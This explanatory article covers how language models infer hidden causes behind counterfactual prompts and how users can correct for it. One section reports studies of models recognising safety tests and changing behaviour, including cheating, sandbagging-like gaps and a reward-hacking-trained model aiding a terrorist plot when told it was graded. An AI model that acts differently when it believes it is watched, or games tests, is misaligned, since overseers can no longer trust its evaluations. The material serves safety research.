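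Sometimes the continuation will reveal the inference, for example by mentioning a hack or a cover-up. But an actor who wanted to deceive readers would write something that looked like ordinary research, so a normal-looking continuation does not rule the inference out. The calculation also describes an ideal predictor. Training rarely tests a real network's probabilities for one-in-a-million events, so they may be much higher or lower than those in the table.

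### Fiction, parody and error

Most false statements in the training data come from novels, jokes, hoaxes and typing errors, not from a secret AI system. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit a serious prompt and an April Fools' post equally well. If the model assigns a joke with that title a thousand times the probability of a real textbook, it will almost always continue with a joke.

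Small inconsistencies can have the same effect. In another of their examples, a user conditions a model on a video that subtly violates the laws of physics, and the model infers that the video comes from an animated film. Similarly, a hospital note might give a patient's temperature as 47 °C. People rarely survive such a temperature, but 47 is an easy typo for 37. A predictor may therefore continue with "No fever, discharged the same day", although the user wanted to know how doctors would treat extreme overheating.

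Prompts about the past can contradict the model's training data. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model trained on data up to 2022 and given a prompt describing a nuclear war in 2020, which its training data show did not happen. They say it is unclear whether the model would treat the prompt as a request for an alternative history, as fiction, or as a sign that somebody has manipulated the record.

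Future dates cause similar trouble. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues reported informal tests in which they asked one version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, even when it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. The evidence was messy, since the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also accepted an article about snow in New York in July, so it did not reliably detect implausible dates.

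Hubinger and colleagues propose supplying more observations, which they think will probably keep the problem from being severe in the long run. A prompt could show the textbook online on several different days, none of them 1 April, along with detailed technical reviews and signed statements from researchers. But ruling out one wrong explanation does not make the intended one likely. If the extra evidence rules out a joke and a real textbook remains a one-in-a-million event, the hidden actor may become the best remaining explanation.

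When a model misjudges what kind of document a counterfactual prompt comes from, the mistake is often easy to notice. The tone turns comic, the characters have implausible names, or the next paragraph corrects the number the user cared about. A serious-sounding continuation is harder to judge, because a novelist can write a convincing news report. Users can ask the model what kind of publication the text comes from, but the answer is only another prediction about the document.

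### Prompts and tests

A predictor may also infer that a text is a prompt, written to see how a model would continue it. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that sufficiently improbable observations would lead to this inference, since the training data would very likely contain examples of prompts. The predictor might then write a longer prompt instead of an answer, or continue as if the text were an entry in a database of prompts.

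They doubted that users could hide the fact that a text is a prompt, because some things are easier to check than to forge. Their example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a very large published number. Anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, but a user faking a document from a world where somebody has found them would have to find them first. They saw more hope in models that recognise a prompt and still predict what would follow if its contents were real. They also expected developers to work on the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only continues its users' questions is useless.

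Post-trained models generally answer questions instead of extending them, but many still infer that somebody has made up the situation in a prompt. When a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness. Safety tests are often counterfactual prompts, describing companies, files and obstacles that do not exist but that the designers hope the model will treat as real. Recognition rates measure how often models notice that the situation is invented.

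*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned about being tested during an information-retrieval task. The later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify alignment tests from transcripts and often understood their precise purpose.

Needham and colleagues studied in 2025 whether models can tell when they are being tested. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided evenly between tests and real use and between chats and tasks where a model acts with tools. Nine models had to identify which transcripts came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the tool-using tasks. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on those tasks and 0.81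 on chats, where the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77. All the models guessed "test" too often. This bias suggests that a user with a real but unusual problem might get an answer meant for an invented one.

These scores show what models can recognise when asked, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests of two Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When testers asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. The rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so counting only those mentions would have suggested that recognition was declining.

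*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of each of six models to tell test prompts from real ones. At each model's best layer, the classifier rated a random test prompt as more likely to be a test than a random real prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the internal states contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the model uses it.

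Anthropic's system cards, which report on the testing of its models, now also include measurements of the models' internal states. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, 6.5% of the model's turns in one set of tests showed internal signs that it recognized it was being tested but did not say so. It said so in 1.1% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

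*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports results from a method in which an investigator examines a model's internal states and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator could connect the model's recognition that it was being evaluated to a specific choice it made. The share of transcripts reaching that score was higher for newer models: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that the card for Mythos 5.2 contains little about how this recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

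OpenAI has studied more directly how recognising a test affects behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. The test checked whether they respected warnings they came across during a task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

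Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. When models correctly guessed that it tested respect for warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it tested resistance to prompt injection (instructions an attacker plants in the material a model reads), they succeeded 22.8% of the time. They may have taken the warning for the attacker's text, which would have given them a reason to ignore it.

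The comparison alone could mislead, because models may guess wrongly in the cases that are hardest anyway. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also supplied the explanation themselves. Telling a model that it was taking a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially increased its success, and telling it a wrong purpose reduced its success. According to Infobae, they consider their matching of test cases to real ones approximate and their sample of six models small.

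Other results suggest that mentioning a test is enough to change some models' behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covered one environment over a couple of days.

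*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports a change in the opposite direction. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but it helped after the researchers added a prompt saying it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible in its environment.

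A better score after safety training can therefore mean that the model behaves better or that it recognises tests more often. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI trained two models against covert actions, which a model hides from its users. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The authors think that greater awareness of the situation probably caused part of the improvement.

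Anthropic looked for the same effect by suppressing the internal signals of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. It found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere, according to the system card passage quoted in the newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers another explanation for the increase, which is that the model may spot misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. In that case, it would also ask this about real users' requests.

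According to Infobae, OpenAI has said that its stronger models detect artificial scenarios from synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. Newer models can detect that a scenario is artificial even when the previous generation did not.

Real text works better than carefully invented text for keeping a model from recognising a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had new models write the next reply. The models judged that they were being tested about as rarely as they did in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The method was harder to apply where the models used tools, because the researchers had to simulate the tools' replies.

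Real conversations contain no signs of invention, but they cannot replace a counterfactual prompt because nobody has a record of a world that did not occur. These studies mostly concern scenarios presented as real, so they do not show how a model treats a question that openly begins with "suppose". Recognising the premise of such a question as invented is not harmful in itself, but it does harm if the model then guesses what the questioner is trying to find out and adjusts its answer to suit.

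A base model may reveal this inference by adding instructions or further questions where the answer should be. A post-trained model may remark that the scenario looks like a test, but the results above show that its silence is only weak evidence that it hasn't inferred this. Users can learn more by giving the same scenario two or three different apparent purposes and checking whether the answer changes.

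### Making use of back inference

The inference that produces these errors also makes prompting useful. If a model infers the author from the text, a user can get better work from it by describing an author who does better work. Hubinger and colleagues showed this by giving another early GPT-3.5 model only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It generated text saying that there was no single solution, followed by general remarks about defining a system's goals. Most documents with such a title would probably say much the same.

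Adding "ARC Technical Report:" to the front of the title changed the continuation. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. The new continuation included a claim to present a full solution, along with a plan for explaining it. The added words contained no information about how to solve the problem. They changed the kind of document the model was predicting from a general essay to a research report, and the model made a more serious attempt.

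According to the paper, each sample was a first try, but two samples from one old, post-trained model are weak evidence. An earlier example that used a future date to get the same improvement was dropped after further tests left it unclear whether the effect was real. The ARC prompt also stated only that the document claimed to solve the problem, so a user could not tell whether the output was the model's best attempt or its prediction of how such a report would sound.

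## Telling the model how the change came about

A predictor infers unwanted causes for a supposed event partly because the prompt does not explain how the event came about. The easiest remedy is to add the explanation, which requires no further training or access to the model's internal states. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested this on how shoppers respond to prices. They also tested an older remedy, describing the shopper and the shop in more detail, and compared the results with a survey of real people.

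### Simulated shoppers

Gui and Toubia chose 40 supermarket products, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola, and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price in steps of 20%. For each product and price, they told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, that it was a customer in a grocery store, asked whether it would buy the product, and collected 50 answers. They also recruited 1,000 people in the United States, excluded nine under rules set in advance, and asked the rest about all 40 products, each at a random price.

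The model's prompts followed normal practice for experiments on people, who usually see one version of a question and do not learn what the researchers are varying. This practice, called blinding, keeps participants from adjusting their answers to what they think the researchers want to find. It works with people because a participant's income, memories and habits exist before the experiment starts. A simulated customer has no such history, so the model has to infer one from the prompt, which includes the price.

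To see these inferences, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in blanks for the customer's last purchase price, a competing brand's price and the number of days until the product expired. All three rose with the price in the prompt. These are sensible guesses about real shops, where a high price for one product usually goes with high prices for similar ones. But changing one price in an experiment does not change what the customer paid last time.

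The simulated purchases were wrong too. People bought less as prices rose, but the simulated customers were most likely to buy at intermediate prices, so their demand curve was an inverted U. The curve kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which real shops seldom charge. The model's guesses about the shop could explain part of the error, since a very low price suggests a product close to its expiry date. The experiment shows that the guesses vary with the price and that the curve is wrong, but not how much of the error comes from each guess.

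Some researchers assume that simulation avoids this problem. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which simulates respondents to a survey about inflation, defines the effect of a treatment on respondent i as

τ_i = g(t = 1; x_i) − g(t = 0; x_i)

Here g is the model's answer, t indicates whether the prompt includes the treatment, and x_i is the respondent's demographic description. Only x_i stays the same between the two prompts, so the two answers may come from two different imagined people. This weakens the justification, which is that a simulation always lets researchers observe the same subject with and without the treatment.

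### Describing the situation in more detail

If the model infers too much from the price, the prompt can state the facts the model would otherwise infer, like the state of the economy in the chip-factory example. Gui and Toubia had the model generate 500 customers for each product, each with an age, income, occupation, household and so on, and then asked about the same customers at every price. This brought the demand curve closer to the human one, but a clear gap remained.

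For Coca-Cola, they also stated that a competing product cost $8.26, the same as Coca-Cola's regular price. The model could no longer infer the competitor's price from Coca-Cola's, but the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. Real demand does not change this abruptly, because many shoppers never check the other price and others care more about the taste.

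Psychologists call giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions "focalism." A fact in a prompt can change a simulated customer's decision in this way because it is there before the customer decides. Controlling for a variable in data about real shoppers does not cause this problem, because the shoppers have already decided.

The experiment's settings may have exaggerated the jump. Gui and Toubia always used the model's most likely answer for each simulated customer, so a fall in the probability of buying from 51% to 49% would turn a purchase into a refusal. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes a similar case in which the model's sampled choices for Pampers changed abruptly at a competitor's price of 30 cents, while the underlying probabilities changed more gradually. But the average demand curves from the two measures were almost indistinguishable, so the sampling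 method probably does not fully explain the jump.

Gui and Toubia also tested how much detail to include. They used a panel of people who had answered the same questions about prices and completed many psychological tests. The error in the table is the average gap between the simulated and real probability of buying, over all products and prices, so an error of 0.10 means ten percentage points.

| Facts stated about each person | Latest additions | Error |
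|---|---|---|
| 14 | Age, education, income and other demographic facts | 0.225 |
| 15 | How hard the person finds it to spend money | 0.097 |
| 17 | Two measures of impatience about money | 0.099 |
| 18 | Dislike of risk | 0.141 |
| 21 | Dislike of losses, financial knowledge, skill with numbers | 0.171 |
| 25 | Four further attitudes, including environmental ones | 0.203 |
| 30 | Five personality traits | 0.193 |

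Adding one well-chosen fact cut the error by more than half, but adding fifteen more then doubled it. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gave the later facts more weight than real shoppers would. They reported only one order of adding the facts, so the experiment does not separate the effect of having many facts from that of having irrelevant ones.

*The Illusion of Intervention* gives evidence that relevance matters. The researchers described simulated Americans by age and sex, showed them a statement for or against making illegal immigration a government priority, and then asked about traits that no statement could change, such as race. The answers differed between the two statements, so the model was imagining different groups of people. The researchers then asked the simulated respondents for more facts about themselves. For each respondent, they randomly picked one set of answers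 from those given after either statement and added it to the description used with both statements.

Adding region, income, education and marital status made the two groups less alike for several models. Adding religion made them more alike for many models, as did adding answers to questions chosen for the topic, such as whether the respondent worked in an industry that often employs immigrants. The method was less reliable when the simulated people talked to a program that recommended books or films, and one model, GPT-OSS-20B, barely responded to it. To choose the right facts, a user has to know which ones connect the supposed event to the outcome, and often nobody knows this for unfamiliar situations.

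### Prompts with more than one right answer

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. A prompting strategy is a rule s that turns each question q into a prompt s(q). The strategy is ambiguous if it turns two questions with different right answers into the same prompt. For example, "The product costs $5. Would the customer buy it?" could stand for the question of how likely a purchase is when somebody sets the price to $5, P(Y | do(D = 5)), or how likely it is when the price is observed to be $5, P(Y | D = 5), where D is the price and Y the purchase.

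No model can answer every question correctly under an ambiguous strategy. Suppose that questions q₁ and q₂ have different right answers but both become the prompt p. The model receives only p, so it gives both questions the same answer, which must be wrong for at least one of them. This is true of any model, including future ones.

A more detailed prompt can have more readings than a short one. In an example from the same work, a customer has read an article about sugar and health, and sees a pack of Coca-Cola with its sugar content, its price and a soda tax. The researcher might have varied the price, the article or the information about sugar, and the facts to hold fixed are different in each case.

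How much the theorem matters depends on what the user wants to know. A researcher who only asks about interventions could always use the short prompt, and a model that always treated it as describing an intervention would make no mistakes for them. Developers could therefore solve the problem for some users by training a model to follow that convention, but the same model would mislead anyone who wanted to know what a price of $5 suggests about the shop. Gui and Toubia call for researchers to agree on unambiguous strategies, since otherwise different teams will use the same prompt for different questions.

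The theorem shows only that the model has a chance of answering an unambiguous prompt correctly, not that it will.

### Unblinding

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is unblinding, which means telling the model that a value in the prompt was set at random, and from what range. In their unblinded prompt, they described the model as an expert in predicting customer behaviour. They told it that the price was drawn uniformly at random between a given minimum and maximum, and that the customer saw only one price and did not know about the draw.

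If the model treats the statement as true, the price carries no information about the customer or the shop, because a random draw is independent of both. Conditioning on the price then gives the same answer as intervening on it. Stating the range also helps, because it shows that an odd price is an ordinary result of the draw.

Unblinding reduced the error for every model that Gui and Toubia tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini the error fell by about a quarter, from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still poor. Answering "50%" to every question would give an error of at most 0.5, so the blinded model did worse than that, and the unblinded model was still wrong by about 40 percentage points on average. The descriptions with 15 facts gave a much smaller error, 0.097, though with a different group of people and different prompts. The study therefore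 doesn't show that unblinding works better than stating the right facts when the user knows them.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their survey answers. They divided the products into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, so the model had to predict demand for kinds of products it had not seen. In a second version, they mixed in 10,000 Amazon purchase records. These records were a poor guide to the effect of prices because they included no occasions when somebody decided not to buy.

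| Training | Error with a blinded test prompt | Error with an unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blinded prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded prompts | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded prompts | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded prompts | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Training on human answers reduced the error far more than wording did, but combining them worked best. The best blinded combination had an error of 0.134, and the best unblinded one had an error of 0.113, about 15% lower. The Amazon records raised the error most when every prompt was blinded, from 0.134 to 0.233. When only the survey's training prompts were unblinded, the error was 0.145.

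Gui and Toubia explain the benefit with a simple equation. Suppose that purchases follow Y = βD + U, where β is the real effect of the price D and U stands for everything else. The slope that a model can learn from data on prices and purchases is

β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

The second term is zero if the price was set at random, and usually nonzero if shops chose it. A model that isn't told how the price was set may learn the right slope from a randomised survey but still attribute part of it to other causes when predicting for a new product.

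Part of the result could be due to labeling alone. The Amazon records used a blinded prompt, so unblinding the survey data also gave it a distinctive label, and a meaningless label such as "dataset A" might have protected the model almost as well. However, the model trained only on blinded prompts, including the Amazon records, had an error of just 0.126 when the test prompt was unblinded. This counts against the labeling explanation, because the model had never seen the unblinded prompt and so could not have learned it as a label.

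### Tests on other models and other questions

The unblinded prompt differed from the blinded one in two ways, because it also changed the model's role from customer to expert. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the price experiment with the original customer prompt and an instruction to reason step by step. One version also included an introduction explaining that each participant saw one of 40 products at one of 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and that the researchers were manipulating the price.

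Without the introduction, GPT-4o again produced an inverted U. In its written reasoning, it treated a price of zero as a likely mistake, so it declined to buy. With the introduction, it treated the product as free, and the probability of buying fell steadily from almost 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. Kong and colleagues got the same pattern of failure and success with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. This is good evidence that the change of role was not necessary. It doesn't isolate the effect of the statement about how the price was set, because the introduction also presented the task as answering a survey question.

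Describing the design was not always enough. Kong and colleagues also simulated a crowdfunding game in which investors decide whether to back inventions of unknown quality. If only one investor backs an invention, the project fails and that investor may receive a bonus. Bad inventions fail more often, so offering the bonus costs their inventors more. In one version, inventors chose whether to offer the bonus, so an offer was evidence of quality. In the other, a random draw assigned the bonus, so it gave no evidence of quality.

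Real investors backed good inventions with a bonus more often when the inventors had chosen to offer it than when a 50% random draw had assigned it. GPT-4o gave the opposite result, both before and after the prompt explained how the bonus came about in each version. Even with this explanation, its simulated investors treated the bonus as extra money in both versions. The model reproduced the human result only when it was also instructed to state its prior beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and compare the expected payoffs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only the explanation, so this weakness may shrink as models get better at reasoning.

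A third game, in which customers could judge a product by the length of the queue for it, gave similar results. The description was enough for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also needed instructions on how to reason.

All three experiments had been published, so a model's training data might have included them. Kong and colleagues reply that memory would have helped the prompts without a description too. But a model could recognise the study only when the prompt describes its design. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) sets out a way to test for memory. It compares prompts that name a famous experiment with prompts that present the same task as routine, using both the textbook material and invented material of the same structure, such as strings of symbols in place of lines of different lengths. An effect that appears only with the name and the textbook material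 probably comes from memory.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), a score for how well simulations reproduced known experimental effects varied by 0.373 between paraphrases of one instruction. Giving the model neutral background information about the experiment did not improve the score, which was 0.433 against a baseline of 0.453. The paper does not say that the background mentioned random assignment, so this is not a direct test of unblinding. But Gui and Toubia compared one unblinded prompt with one blinded prompt, so the gain they measured could partly reflect the choice of words. Their case is stronger because the gain appeared on every model they tested, and testing several paraphrases of each prompt would strengthen it further.

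Their measure of error raises a separate doubt, because it compares levels of buying when the question is how price affects buying. If 60% of people buy at a low price and 40% at a high one, a model that predicts 50% at both prices is off by only ten points each time but misses the effect entirely. A model that predicts 90% and 70% is off by 30 points each time but gets the effect exactly right.

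Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this happens in practice. They had three models simulate 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on messages about climate change. Across countries, how closely the simulated answers matched the real ones barely predicted how well the simulation estimated the messages' effects (rank correlation 0.10). Showing a model examples from similar people made its answers more lifelike, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Unblinding should therefore be judged by the estimated effects it produces. Kong and colleagues' falling demand curves are direct evidence on that point, though they checked only that demand fell with price, not by how much.

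### Rewriting a question

The same approach can be used for questions that have nothing to do with shopping. Suppose that a user wants to know whether extra tutoring helps children with mathematics, and writes:

> Maya is 12 and has three hours of mathematics tutoring a week. What is the probability that she will pass her mathematics test at the end of the year?

Children often get tutoring because they are struggling, so a predictor may infer from the three hours that Maya is behind. If the user asks again with no tutoring, the model may imagine a stronger pupil and give a higher probability, which would make tutoring look harmful. An unblinded version could be:

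> A school district is studying mathematics tutoring. For one year, each of its 12-year-olds gets between zero and four hours a week, chosen by a lottery in which every number is equally likely. The child's marks and the parents' wishes play no part. Maya is one of these children, and the lottery gave her three hours. What is the probability that she will pass her mathematics test at the end of the year?

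The user would ask this five times, changing only the number of hours, and compare the answers. The prompt specifies what varies, over what range, and which usual causes no longer apply. Both versions ask about Maya in the third person, so a change in the model's role cannot explain a difference between their answers. If the user knows Maya's marks from last year, they should add them, because they are relevant to the result and were fixed before the lottery. Adding her favourite colour or the size of her school would only give the model more details to overweight. Because wording alone can change the answers, the user should also try several paraphrases of each version.

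The rewritten prompt reveals that there is an experiment, which weakens blinding, since blinding is meant to keep people from guessing what an experiment is for. A model may infer that the researchers expect tutoring to work, or recall published trials of tutoring and repeat their results. Recalling good trials is useful if the user wants a forecast, but it does not show that the model would handle an unfamiliar question the same way.

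### Whether the model believes the statement

In a real trial, the lottery itself breaks the link between a child's marks and the amount of tutoring, whether or not the children believe it took place. A prompt contains only a claim that there was a lottery, and the model has to infer how likely that claim is to be true. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) makes a related point about A/B tests, which compare two versions of something by randomly assigning people to them. Such a test is correct by design with human subjects, but if models replace them, its correctness has to be assumed.

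The effect of disbelief is easy to calculate for the chip factories. Let b be the probability that the model gives to a claim that something unrelated to the economy halted them. If the claim is false, suppose that the halt had its usual causes. The model's forecast for the research institutes is then

b · P(Y | do(H)) + (1 − b) · P(Y | H)

With b = 1 this gives 0.89, the interventional answer. With b = 0.9 it gives 0.83, and with b = 0.5 it gives 0.62, which is not the answer to either question.

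The value of b depends on the subject. Shops test prices and schools run lotteries, so a predictor has seen many true statements of this kind. Nobody has used a lottery to decide whether to halt the world's chip factories, so a text that claims somebody did is more likely to be a thought experiment or a novel. A user could name a more believable cause, such as a contaminated shipment of gas, but that cause would have effects of its own. Unblinding is therefore more credible for interventions that people already carry out than for extreme scenarios, where a user has the fewest other sources of evidence.

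Human data can show whether a model's answers are reliable, but only for interventions that somebody has tried. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, only certain statistical methods for adjusting a model's predictions to match human results recovered the true effects in thousands of A/B tests from the website Upworthy. Researchers cannot check whether the conditions that make this work hold for a new treatment, and those conditions become less plausible the more the treatment differs from past ones.

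Telling a model about causes can also fail to correct its predictions. Li and Ji found that GPT-4o-mini linked people's beliefs about climate change too closely to their actions, with a correlation of 0.39 among simulated participants and 0.11 among real ones. When they told the model not to assume this link, the error in the estimated effects on action grew by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points for all three messages they tested. Telling it that behaviour usually changes less and more slowly than attitudes reduced the error by 2.1 points for one message, left it almost unchanged for another and increased it by 8.1 points for the third.

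## Computing an interventional answer from several prompts

An unblinded prompt gives the right answer only if the model treats the stated cause as true and then reasons correctly from it. A user can avoid relying on either by doing the causal step outside the model. The user asks several ordinary forecasting questions, which a predictor can answer by conditioning without imagining an intervention, and then combines the answers with the adjustment formula.

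### The procedure

1. List the plausible common causes of the condition and the outcome. The model can suggest some, but the user decides which belong on the list.
2. Ask how probable each cause is, in a fresh conversation that does not mention the condition.
3. Ask how probable the outcome is given the condition and each state of the causes.
4. Average the answers from step 3, using the answers from step 2 as weights.

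The result is the adjustment formula, Σ_z P(z) · P(Y | x, z), where z is a state of the listed causes and x is the condition.

In the chip factory example, with an economic crisis as the only common cause, the model must be asked three questions: how likely a severe crisis is, how likely research institutes are to publish normally if there is a crisis and the factories halt, and how likely they are to do so if the factories halt without a crisis. With the earlier numbers, averaging the last two answers, weighted by the probability of a crisis or no crisis, again gives 0.89.

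The correction depends on step 2. If the user asks about the crisis after mentioning the halt, a good predictor gives 0.91 instead of 0.02, and the average returns to 0.35, the ordinary conditional probability. A user can easily do this by accident, for example by asking for all the numbers in one prompt.

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of causes. Five yes-or-no causes have 32 combinations, and each needs a weight and a forecast. Describing a few mutually exclusive scenarios is more practical. It also keeps each prompt short, which helps because models can rely too heavily on stated facts. A user asking about a particular past year should weight the scenarios by what they know about that year.

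### Why consequences stay off the list

The list should contain only things that the condition cannot change. Suppose that in calm years a halt causes a shortage of computers half the time. Shortages have no other cause, and a halt affects research in no other way. If institutes publish normally with probability 0.85 in a shortage and 0.95 otherwise, the probability after a halt is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.90, as before. A user who mistakes the shortage for a common cause will ask how likely a shortage is without mentioning the halt. Halts are rare in calm years, so the answer is almost zero. The formula then gives about 0.95, and the halt appears to do almost no harm.

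Common effects, which statisticians call colliders, cause a different error. Suppose a government opens an inquiry whenever factories halt or research declines. Among years with an inquiry, every year without a halt must have had a decline in research. Halts would therefore appear to help research even if the two were unrelated.

### The effect of a missing cause

Now suppose that an international treaty can also halt the factories. The treaty restricts advanced computing and directly limits some research. The numbers are again illustrative.

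| | Crisis | Treaty | Ordinary year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Probability of a halt | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Probability of normal publishing after a halt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the probability of each kind of year together with a halt: 0.01, 0.015 and 0.00093, which add up to 0.02593. The plain conditional is then:

P(Y | H) = (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.015 × 0.6 + 0.00093 × 0.9) / 0.02593 = 0.50

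The interventional answer weights the three kinds of year by their prior probabilities:

P(Y | do(H)) = 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.93 × 0.9 = 0.87

A user who thinks only of the crisis will ask the model about a halt in a year without a crisis. Treaties are in force in 5% of years without a crisis, but in 94% of such years that have a halt. A good predictor therefore answers 0.62, which is close to the figure for a treaty. The user then computes 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.62 = 0.61, which is 26 points too low even though the user carried out every step correctly.

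| Causes on the list | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Treaty only | 0.36 |
| Crisis only | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.87 |

Adjusting for some of the causes can be worse than adjusting for none. Adjusting only for the treaty gives 0.36, because a crisis causes 91% of the halts in years without a treaty, and the formula gives those years a weight of 0.95.

Omitting a cause can distort the answer even if that cause is very improbable. If the treaty had a probability of 1 in 1,000, adjusting for the crisis alone would still give 0.82 instead of the correct 0.89, because a halt is 300 times as likely with a treaty as in an ordinary year. The rarer a condition is in ordinary circumstances, the more easily an improbable missing cause can distort the answer, so the method is least reliable for far-fetched suppositions.

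A user can look for missing causes by asking the model why the factories halted in a year without a crisis. The model should usually suggest a treaty. The user then adds the treaty to the list and asks again, and can stop when the remaining explanations, such as contaminated gas, affect research only by halting the factories. If the condition is extremely improbable, the remaining explanations may be hoaxes and hidden actors, and the user may never reach a point where it is safe to stop.

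### Sampling in the order of a causal graph

Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, automate a version of this procedure. The user supplies a causal graph and, for each variable, a fixed set of sentences that express its possible values. A program then goes through the variables in causal order. For each one, it gives the language model only the text of that variable's direct causes and samples one of the permitted sentences according to the probabilities the model assigns them.

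The toy example has five variables: a person's name, a friend's name, the weather, whether the person goes to the gym or for a run outside, and whether their marathon time will improve. In the first graph, the weather affects both the choice of exercise and the marathon time. The prompt for the exercise contains the person's name and the weather. The prompt for the marathon time contains the friend's name and the weather but not the exercise, because this graph has no arrow from exercise to marathon time. Exercise therefore cannot affect the result, whatever the model has learned about gyms and marathons.

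To intervene, the program writes the exercise sentence itself instead of sampling it from the model, then continues as before. It had already sampled the weather from a prompt that did not mention exercise, so the model cannot infer snow from going to the gym. The order of the prompts likewise prevents inference from the intervention back to any other variable that comes earlier in the graph.

Bynum and Cho also reversed the arrows, so that the exercise and the marathon time both influenced the weather. Neither affects the weather in reality, but the generated data still followed the graph. They used GPT-2 to draw 1,000 records from each graph. Controlling for the weather weakened the link between exercise and marathon time when the weather was a common cause, and strengthened it when the weather was a collider.

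Counterfactuals require one more step. The program records every value it draws, including those of the hidden background variables. To compute what would have happened to one person, it changes the exercise, keeps the background and everything else the exercise does not affect, and draws the consequences again. Because the background is already recorded, the program can skip Pearl's first step, which is to infer it. *CausalSynth* (2026), another method for generating artificial data, does the same by storing the random noise behind each record. According to its paper, if software has learned the graph from data, the counterfactuals are exact only for the graph it selected, which may not be the true one.

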